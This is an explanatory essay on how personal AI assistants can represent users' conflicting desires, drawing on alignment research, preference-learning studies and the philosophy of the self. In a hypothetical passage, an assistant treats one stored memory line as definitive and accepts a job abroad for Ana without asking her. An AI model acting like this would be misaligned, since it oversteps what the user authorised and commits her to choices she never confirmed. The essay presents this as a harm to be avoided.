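# How a personal AI can represent a user's conflicting desires and values without choosing one "real" self

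## What it means to want incompatible things, and what a user model is

A personal AI is an assistant that acts for one person. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to generate more. Their tasks range from booking a table to drafting a reply to an employer. The assistant needs a user model for any of these tasks, which is whatever an AI system stores or learns about one person in order to predict, advise or act for them.

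Designers have mostly looked for one consistent set of preferences to put in the user model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. This approach reduces a person's values to preferences and considers a system good if it satisfies them. But people want things that exclude each other, rank their values differently at work and at home, and change their minds. An assistant that has to send one reply or book one flight may find that what it knows about its user supports several answers, each reflecting something the user sincerely wants or values. What it ought to do then depends a good deal on why there are several. The possible reasons are easy to confuse because many of them produce the same record, in which the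 person chose one thing on Monday and another on Thursday.

### Kinds of conflict

The simplest case is a pair of desires that nobody could satisfy together. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a person who pursues income to support their family and finds that the extra work undermines the commitment it was meant to serve. When both desires concern the same thing, such as a job offer, and the person stands by both, the conflict is usually called ambivalence. Some apparent conflicts disappear once someone spells out the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person who prefers a dog to a cat may mean a dog and no cat, or may already own a cat and want a dog as well.

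A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The second want is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who built a theory of the self on such desires, wrote in 1971 that an unwilling addict can describe what moves him to take the drug as "a force other than his own" (quoted on a Pomona College teaching page). Whether the wish to quit outranks the craving is a question about the authoritative self, the version of a person whose wishes settle what that person really wants.

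Other preferences depend on the setting. Someone may choose quiet restaurants for clients and noisy ones for friends without being undecided. The assistant has difficulty only when it is asked to "book us somewhere for Friday" and does not know who "us" is. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define this case in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*: each stored preference holds only in its own range of situations, the ranges do not overlap, and the request leaves out which situation applies. The list of options can also be the setting. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest would rather stay for tea than go home, but hurries home on the next visit when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

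A user's desires can vary over time in two ways that call for different treatment. A woman who ate meat until last year and is now a vegetarian has changed, so the older evidence about her is out of date. A man who takes up running every spring, meets some friction, drops it and tries again has not settled on either running or not running. Yang and colleagues call this second pattern oscillation. In such cases, the most recent entry in the record is no better a guide than the one before it.

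Some values are incommensurable, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the standard example, from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. The careers do not seem equal either, because if they were, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, and it does not seem to. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think that one career is better but the chooser does not know which. Others think that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so some cases are borderline even when all the facts are known. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. More facts about the two careers would be sure to help only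 on the first of these views.

Preferences can be cyclic, as in the encyclopedia's example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because box 1 has the nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 because box 2 has the nicer green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because box 3 has the nicer blue ball. Each preference is sensible on its own, but together they leave the buyer with no best box.

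Finally, some inconsistency is noise. People misread a question, or tick 5 where they ticked 6 two weeks earlier. Researchers who build digital twins (language models prompted or trained to answer as a particular person would) estimate this noise by asking the same people the same questions twice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that one set of twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again themselves. Dividing the first figure by the second gives people a self-consistency of roughly 82%. The remaining 18 points are an upper limit on noise, since some of those people will have changed their minds or answered in a different frame of mind.

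Averaging works well for random noise but poorly for nearly everything else on this list. If a user prefers quiet restaurants with clients and noisy ones with friends, averaging those preferences produces a moderately noisy restaurant that suits neither group.

### Ana's choice

The example from here on is Ana, an invented person who has to choose between a post abroad (A), her present job (B) and part-time work (C). A fourth option, A+, is the post abroad with paid trips home. A priority is one consistent way of ranking options, and Ana has three: her career, her family and the novel she is writing. Each option has a score from 0 to 10 under each priority.

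| Option | Career | Family | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: post abroad | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| B: present job | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| C: part-time work | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| A+: post abroad with paid trips home | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Among the first three options, a different one scores highest on each priority. A+ is as good as A for Ana's career and slightly better for her family and her novel. Each column has its own scale, with 10 at the top, so a 10 under Career may not be worth the same to her as a 10 under Novel. Philosophers would call each column a partial preference. A total preference, by contrast, is what Ana wants all things considered, and she may not have one.

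### What a user model contains

Designers build user models in three main forms. The oldest is a scoring function that a system learns from the person's behaviour or answers. Its ancestor is the utility function of economics, an assignment of numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number:

$$u(A) > u(B) \quad \text{exactly when the person prefers } A \text{ to } B.$$

Such a function exists only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or values them exactly equally. Transitivity means that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The ornament buyer's preferences aren't transitive, because each of her three boxes would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first. The preferences of Raz's would-be lawyer aren't complete if he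 really finds neither career better and doesn't find them equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways a person's preferences can be incomplete, which differ in whether the gaps can be filled. Ana may have a ranking that she hasn't yet worked out, and spending an evening going over the rent and school fees would reveal it. Or several rankings may be open to her, with nothing yet determining which she will reach. Or the goods may be so different that no amount of thought would make them comparable. A gap can also be harmless, since someone who knows that she likes A best of five options doesn't need to rank the other four.

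To learn a scoring function from real people, engineers have to allow for mistakes. The most common way, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is to assume that better options are more likely choices but not certain ones:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably they choose well. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that they take the best option approaches 1. The system infers the utilities from the choices it observes. Preferences inferred from what a person chooses, rather than from what they say, are called revealed preferences.

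Suppose a man orders coffee every morning and tea every afternoon, so his record shows equal numbers of each. If the model does not take in the time of day, the formula can fit that record only if he values the drinks equally or if β is zero, meaning he chooses at random. Both are false, and the model would describe a man who did not care which he drank in the same way. An engineer can fix this by adding the hour as an input, but has to suspect beforehand that the hour matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scoring functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where, they argue, people usually know how to trade quality against cost and a single score describes them well enough. They object to using such a score for a whole life, because it then assumes that preferences are complete and stay fixed across settings and years.

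The second form is text. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) list the main ways to fit a language model to an individual. The developer or the user can place a written profile in front of every conversation, the system can fetch personal information from an outside store when it seems relevant, or the developer can adjust the model itself using that person's feedback. The information may be explicit, such as a stated preference or an uploaded document, or inferred from how the person talks. Assistants with a memory work largely by fetching. They keep short statements about the user from past sessions and retrieve some of them later. Text can express things that a score cannot, such as "Ana would take the post abroad if it were only a matter of her career", though a system may not keep the "if" when it records this.

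A digital twin is supposed to answer in the person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text covering personality, reasoning, economic choices and other topics. They then put new questions to both the twins and the people, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were slightly better at telling people apart. Their answers correlated with the real ones at about 0.20 on average, against 0.145 for the demographic version. If 500 answers add so little about the individual, they probably don't capture that person's particular conflicts. Peng and colleagues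 also list "hyper-rationality" among five systematic distortions in their twins, and a twin that is more rational than the person is likely to be more consistent as well.

### False coherence

That tidiness is false coherence, meaning consistency that appears in the user model but not in the person. Ignoring a slip of the finger does not create false coherence, because the person's preference was consistent and only the answer was wrong. It arises when the system treats one of the other kinds of conflict as noise, or removes the conflict before anyone can examine it.

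People sometimes remove contradictions from user profiles on purpose. The instructions for preparing profiles in *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test) for personalised AI, call for searching each person's likes and dislikes for contradictions and replacing one side of each with a keyword that does not clash. One sample contradiction is liking yoga and disliking stretching, a combination that plenty of people who go to yoga classes would recognise in themselves. *PersonaLens* (2025), another such benchmark, includes a prompt for a language model to label a profile 0 or 1 according to whether its preferences or values conflict, within one area of life or between two. Such checks are practical because an assistant is far easier to grade when every question about the user has one right answer. But a test with only consistent users can't show how an assistant treats someone whose preferences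 or values conflict.

False coherence also arises without any clean-up. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a system which collapses several layers of preference into a single objective favours whichever signals are easiest to observe. In Ana's case, the system can record her clicks on the job sites she opens at lunch, but not her evenings with her family. The alternative is a plural model, a user model that keeps several of a person's priorities separate and lets them conflict.

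The harm to the user comes when the assistant acts. Yang and colleagues warn that an assistant which treats one of several conflicting memories as definitive may misjudge the user's present state, give advice that does not fit the situation, or carry out a choice the user never confirmed. Suppose Ana spends an hour one evening talking to her assistant about promotion, and it stores the line "Ana wants to move abroad". A week later a recruiter writes with the offer. Ana is busy and tells the assistant to deal with her messages, so it accepts the post. The stored line makes this the obvious reply, and the assistant has no record of her family or her novel that might have led it to ask her first.

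## Why behaviour, stated wishes and later judgements disagree

The line "Ana wants to move abroad" came from one evening's conversation, and other evidence would have led to different lines. At lunch Ana opens listings for jobs overseas. When she asks her assistant to help with the job search, she asks for part-time work. She gives five stars to an article about a novelist who left a law firm. On Sunday she wishes she had spent less of the week on job sites and more with her family. All of this is sincere, but each piece of evidence comes from a different moment and is about a different question. An assistant also gets far more of some kinds of evidence than of others.

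### What each signal records

Clicks, purchases and viewing times are the most plentiful evidence, because users produce them without trying. They show what a person chose from the options available, but not why. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

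People's choices also depend on how soon they can have each reward. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research on present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are far off, then choose the quicker one once it is available. A system that logs only the final choice has no record of the earlier plan.

An explicit request can express a wish that behaviour does not yet show, such as Ana's wish to revise a novel when she has not had time to start. But people have limited insight into their own preferences. According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), someone may know that one plate of nachos looks better than another without knowing how they judged this. If an assistant asks that person for a general rule about food, the answer may be a guess. The article therefore recommends adding stated preferences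 to behavioural data rather than replacing one with the other.

A person's ratings depend partly on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although the odds were the same.

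People who judge a choice afterwards have the advantage of knowing how it turned out, but their judgement can still be distorted. They often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. Reflection can also change the view that it is supposed to report. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants discussed which patient should receive a donor kidney. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Their later view may well be better, but they might not have reached it that day without the question.

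### An impulsive and a reflective process in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how badly behaviour can mislead a platform, even one that cares only about its users' wellbeing. In the model a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. An impulsive process reacts to the current item and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next. A reflective process looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app at all, and it decides whether to stay whenever the impulsive process has not already done so. Four quantities describe the situation:

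- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective process, for as long as it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective process wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

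A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective process is still interested. It has a probability of $1-q$ of being finished after each item, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. After that the user would like to leave but cannot do so until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs the user $W$. Adding the phases together gives the expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$:

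$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, the user foresees this and stays away, so both benefit and length are zero. The platform can measure $T$, its measure of engagement, but cannot directly measure $S$.

Suppose $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. The first phase then lasts five items and brings a benefit of 2 per item, or 10 in total. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

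| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

At 0.9 the user looks at fourteen items, nine of them after the point where they would have liked to stop, and gets almost nothing from the session. A platform that measured satisfaction by session length would rate this nearly three times as high as the first row. With one more small increase, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users, and this result is one possible explanation.

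Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more, so we can't tell from session length alone whether a change helped. Starting from the first row, suppose the platform improves its content so that $q$ rises to 0.9 and $\bar v$ to 3.1. Sessions double to ten items and the benefit rises from 10 to 21. If the platform had instead doubled sessions by raising $p$ to about 0.83, the benefit would have fallen to 5.

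The same harm can occur without impulse. If $p$ stays at zero while $q$ rises to 0.9 and $\bar v$ drops to 1.5, sessions again last ten items and the benefit is again 5. This can happen when someone who needed one short instructional video is given a long series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement will benefit its users nearly as much as it could.

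Less temptation isn't always better either, because people often value the content they find hard to put down. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the benefit peaks at about 11.5 when $p$ is 0.55, then falls to zero when $p$ is about 0.94, where sessions are longest, at nearly twenty items.

A platform needs other evidence to tell which case it is in. It can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. It can check whether fewer people are visiting while those who do visit stay longer. It can also suggest a break, which someone still interested will ignore and someone caught by impulse may use to leave. A personal assistant could do the same with Ana's lunch hours.

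Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data from a real platform. They acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective set as the person's actual preferences. The impulsive process gets its own enjoyment from each item, but $S$ does not include it. Someone who thought an idle hour of silly videos had value in itself would include that enjoyment, and the lower rows of the table would look less bad. Philosophers disagree about whether the reflective self has the authority to determine a person's actual preferences.

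### Recommending what people would ideally read

A recommendation system can try to learn the reflective preference directly. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people to rate 52 social media posts of news articles on how much they would actually want to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for a new person from that person's reactions to other posts.

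In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts and were then each recommended one of the remaining ten articles. One group got the article the model predicted they would actually most want to read, another got the one it predicted they would ideally choose, and a control group got one at random. Both personalised recommendations did better than the random one on every measure. The actual and ideal recommendations were often the same article, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Personal finance tips came up more often as an ideal choice, and a paternity scandal more often as an actual one.

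| Outcome (ratings on a 7-point scale) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone eventually read the recommended article, so the ratings also came from people who had not chosen it. People in the ideal group were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to think the company had their interests at heart.

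These results are good evidence that clicks and considered judgements diverge, and that software can learn to predict both. They are weaker evidence that the ideal recommendations were better for people. Participants who received them enjoyed their reading less, by half a point, and whether the recommendations were better overall depends on how much that matters. Khambatta and colleagues write that the ideal approach is not better in every respect. The questions also overlap, because an article that someone would ideally want to read is almost by definition one they expect to feel better off for having read. In addition, each person read only one article, in a paid online study. Someone who is glad to have read one article on pensions may not want a month of them, and the difference in willingness to use the service again was the smallest in the table.

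### The same question on different days

Khambatta and colleagues asked for each preference once, as most systems do when they ask at all. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked again. They showed participants pairs of invented patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of the facts about them shuffled so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

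The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people, of whom 52 answered enough questions for the analysis. On the three repeated pairs of patients with an obvious answer, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and could work three times as many hours afterwards. On the hard pairs, people made their usual choice between 86% and 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The smaller study, with 19 people in the analysis and simpler patient descriptions, found somewhat more stable answers.

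Carelessness doesn't explain these inconsistent answers well. After each choice a window asked participants to confirm it, and they changed their answer to a repeated pair less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one pair. Answers varied most when the two patients were nearly equal under a person's own weighting of the facts. One would expect this from someone torn between two considerations, and Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that forcing such a person to pick can itself produce answers that look inconsistent. But someone who thinks the patients are equally deserving and picks either would leave a similar record of answers without ever changing their view.

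Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, only about six points more than models of two different people, which agreed on 73.4%. The true gap is probably wider, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and so had more data. Agreement for an artificial respondent who followed one fixed rule was 88.6%, so imperfect fitting accounts for a good part of the disagreement between models of the same person, but not all of it.

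In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who answered similar questions in three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time. About half belonged to groups that, on average, came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A system should trust these people's later answers if they were working out what mattered to them, but their early answers if they were getting tired. Another 153 people were unstable both in their answers and in how much weight they gave each fact. Models trained on each individual's choices mispredicted these people much more often than the most stable group, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for one type of model. In most tests, the errors also grew with time since training.

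Both studies are limited because their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and two weeks is a short time for values to change. Still, Ana's decision about the post abroad resembles the hard pairs more than the easy ones, so an assistant that asks her only once will not learn how firmly she holds her answer.

### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over many sessions, don't reveal why someone's answers changed. A mathematical result underlies this difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the best case, a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation, and ask whether it could work out what the person wants.

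They divide the person into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner $g$ turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The system knows only the resulting behaviour $\pi$:

$$g(R) = \pi$$

Finding $R$ from this is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed. Several accounts fit the guest with the potato chips:

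- He wants to eat every chip he eats, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid every chip he eats, and he reliably does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing, and his hand goes to the bowl by reflex.
- He wants about ten chips, and his self-control is poor when the bowl is in front of him.

Most people would pick the last. But all four predict the same behaviour, at this party and at every other, so watching him for longer can't rule any of them out. The second account works because two reversals cancel. Let $-g$ be a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-g)(R) = g(-R)$. Then

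$$(-g)(-R) = g(R) = \pi$$

and a person who wants the reverse of everything, and pursues it in reverse, is indistinguishable from the original.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The first three accounts need hardly any information beyond a description of the behaviour. The sensible account must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest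 account would therefore favour the absurd ones. It also wouldn't separate the sensible account from its mirror image, which is longer by little more than two minus signs.

The results about short programs depend on using a reasonable programming language, a notion that nobody has defined satisfactorily. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for, but do not prove, their conjecture that the sensible account is more complex. They would accept the objection that no engineer would build a system that took people to want the opposite of everything they do. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and lapses, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

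Telling an assistant "I wish I ate fewer chips" is also something a person does, so the assistant cannot escape the problem by asking. The statement is evidence of a wish only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say and know their own minds. That is a good assumption for most requests, but less good for the kidney questions, where many sincere people gave both answers.

Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a method. The formula with $\beta$ that many systems use to learn from choices treats every departure from a person's best option as random error. Keswani and colleagues mention training methods that give more weight to a person's latest choices, which suits someone who has changed their mind, and others that guard against unreliable answers, which suits someone who was tired. For the people who came to rely on fewer facts, the choice between these methods determines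 whether their later answers are treated as an improvement or an error, and engineers cannot make that choice from the data alone.

Calling one of Ana's signals noise is the same kind of judgement. A developer who discounts her lunchtime clicks as procrastination has decided that her interest in the post abroad doesn't reflect what she wants. Another developer could keep the clicks and discount her Sunday regrets as guilt, and the resulting assistant would send her more overseas listings. Both developers would be working from the same log, and their models could predict what she does in her next lunch hour equally well.

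## Which self should count: proposals for a single authoritative version of a person

A developer who discounts Ana's lunchtime clicks, or her Sunday regrets, needs a reason to think that one version of Ana has more right than the others to settle what she wants. Philosophers have proposed giving this authority to the desires she endorses, the values she would defend, or the desires she would have if she knew all the facts. Some economists have proposed giving it to the choices she would make if she made no mistakes. If any of these proposals worked, a user model could keep one set of preferences and treat whatever conflicts with it as noise.

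### The self that endorses its desires

As Frankfurt (1971) points out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, someone can want to do a thing while feeling nothing about it, while believing that he does not want to, or while wanting much more strongly not to. An assistant therefore could not tell from a list of everything Ana wants which desires she stands behind. Frankfurt thinks this depends on what a person wants his own desires to be. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced the capacity to have desires about one's own desires to people's ability to step back and observe their own minds, approving of some of what they find and disapproving of the rest.

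A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug to understand them better, but has no wish to take it. For Frankfurt, the important kind of desire about desires is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same physical dependence and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The wanton addict may have the same two desires and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew it if it began to fade. In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict makes the desire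 to refrain "more truly his own" by siding with it, which is why he can say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict makes the craving his own in the same way.

All three men would have identical purchase records, so an assistant that followed Frankfurt would need to know how each man regards his craving. It would then help the unwilling addict stop, but nothing in the willing addict's wishes would give it grounds to interfere.

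In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a second-order volition should have more authority than the desires it is about. It is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict increases "the number of contenders" without giving any of them a special position. A person might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict does not care which of his first-order desires wins. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question, as does appealing to a desire of any higher order.

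Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, writing that someone who identifies decisively with a desire has decided that no further questions about it remain. Watson called this arbitrary. The philosopher Adrian Piper objected that a person cannot simply decide whether questions remain, because they will keep arising about an unresolved matter however decisive the person has been.

Frankfurt gave a fuller answer in his 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which Peeters (2016) discusses in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt compares a person examining a desire to someone checking a sum. She could go on checking forever, but once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, stopping is not arbitrary. In the same way, a person can stop examining a desire when he finds no conflict or doubt about it. By deciding in its favour he makes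 it fully his own, and a rival desire that he rejects becomes an "outlaw", which he still feels but no longer counts as part of himself.

The comparison works well for someone who is unsure whether she has thought enough. It works less well for someone with two desires that pull against each other, as Holton (2009) notes in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes. A sum has a right answer for the checks to agree on. When a person chooses between desires, nothing guarantees that his decisions will even be consistent with each other. Suppose Ana decides for the post abroad over her present job, for her present job over part-time work, and for part-time work over the post abroad. Frankfurt could say that each losing desire is banished for good, but then the result depends on the order in which she takes the decisions:

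- If she first compares the post abroad with her present job, she ends up in part-time work.
- If she first compares her present job with part-time work, she ends up abroad.
- If she first compares part-time work with the post abroad, she keeps her present job.

Each route gives her a different authoritative self.

Some critics think that disowning a desire can also do harm. Peeters reports an argument by the philosopher David Velleman about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the effort to cut himself off from the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who rejects a desire in Frankfurt's sense knows he has it. That is a fair defense of the person, but it doesn't justify deleting the rejected desire from a user model, which would then have no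 record of something the user still feels and may act on.

In 1992 Frankfurt revised the theory again and made identification depend on whether a person is satisfied with his desires, meaning he has no inclination to change them. But someone like Ana, who stands behind both her career and her family, is not satisfied with either desire overriding the other. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires can leave a person with no preference about which desire should move him, and that in severe cases it "destroys him as a person". For a user model, his theory identifies an authoritative self in people who have already taken sides, who are the people an assistant least needs help representing.

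### The self as its considered values

Watson himself proposes that people have two sources of motivation, and that the authoritative one is their judgement of what is good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in doing it. On Watson's view, a scoring function would give these acts no positive score, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh.

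Two men who give up sex show why the difference matters. One decides that celibacy will make his life more fulfilling, but he regards sex as valuable and giving it up as a loss. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he is losing nothing. If an assistant recorded only "does not want sex", the note would be correct for both men but would miss the first man's sense of loss. Similarly, if Ana turns down the post abroad, she may still mind the harm to her career, and a note that she "does not want to move" would leave this out.

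For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends he would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Together with his factual beliefs, they produce a judgement about the best thing to do, all things considered. He acts freely when that judgement determines what he does, but cravings and fits of temper can move him independently of it.

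This gives Watson an answer to the regress he found in Frankfurt. People who deliberate usually ask which course is most worth pursuing, and do not begin by inspecting their own desires. Once they judge one course best, they naturally want their desire for it to prevail over the others. The judgement has authority because a person cannot step outside all of his values at once. He can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others he keeps.

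Watson does not rank duty above pleasure, or Ana's Sunday regrets above her lunch hours. Many people value food and sex partly because they have appetites for them, and would think it a loss to be without those appetites. And a sense of duty may come only from upbringing. Watson describes a person who is reluctant to move away from his family and feels guilty at the thought, although he does not judge on reflection that he ought to stay. His guilt has no more authority than a craving. So if Ana regrets neglecting her family, an assistant would have to find out whether she thinks she ought to spend more time with them or only feels bad when she does not.

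Asking Ana what she values can also give unreliable answers. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that he calls something worthwhile only while he wants it. An hour of talking about promotion might have this effect on Ana. What she says that evening is better evidence of her values if she repeats it on an ordinary day.

The best-known counterexample is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, because he has learned to regard Jim as someone else's property. He has a chance to turn Jim in but cannot bring himself to do it. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement akrasia, and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder coined "inverse akrasia" in 1999 for cases in which the act is better than the judgement. Llobera (2017) quotes their definition in *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera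 persona*. Arpaly and Schroeder think Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he does not recognise it as a reason. If Huck's actions show his deepest commitment, then the values he would state when calm are not the best guide to who he is.

Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue*, arguing that following one's best judgement can sometimes be the less rational course, because the judgement itself may be badly mistaken (quoted in *Rational Akrasia*, a 2009 philosophy blog post). Suppose Ana concludes that a serious person would take the post abroad. She tells her assistant to remind her about the form every morning, but each time she finds a reason not to sign it. An assistant built on Watson's theory would treat the delay as weakness of will and might offer to submit the form for her. But she may be delaying because she has noticed, without being able to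 say so, how much she would miss her daughter's last years at home.

Watson could reply that Huck never really held the values of a slave-owning society. On this view, he had only absorbed them, like the man who feels guilty about leaving his family, and could have discarded them if he had thought for himself. This is plausible for Huck's principles, but it does not make his sympathy for Jim a considered value, since he would not have defended that sympathy in a cool moment either. In 1987, Watson conceded that people can freely and wholeheartedly do things they do not judge to be best.

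Other philosophers respond to Huck by locating the real self in what a person cares about, whether or not the person endorses it. The most detailed version is Chandra Sripada's, which Rudy-Hiller describes in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*. On this account, to care about something is to be motivated by it, to want to stay motivated, to tend to judge it favourably and to have feelings that rise and fall with how it fares. People can be wrong about what they care about. Their cares can also conflict openly, and Sripada calls this a "mosaic" conception of the self. On this view, Ana has a real self without having to choose between her career and her family.

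Rudy-Hiller tests such theories by imagining a second Huck who feels the same sympathy for Jim but overcomes it and turns him in. This boy seems to deserve blame, yet on Sripada's view the act does not express his real self. In another example, a young admirer of Ayn Rand is kind by nature but forces herself to refuse a charity's request because she believes in selfishness. Rudy-Hiller concludes that philosophers should stop talking about real selves when they discuss blame. His cases show that principles a person sincerely holds and acts on can't be dismissed as foreign to her. They don't settle which of her wishes an assistant should follow, though, since she can be fully responsible for a choice that was unlike her.

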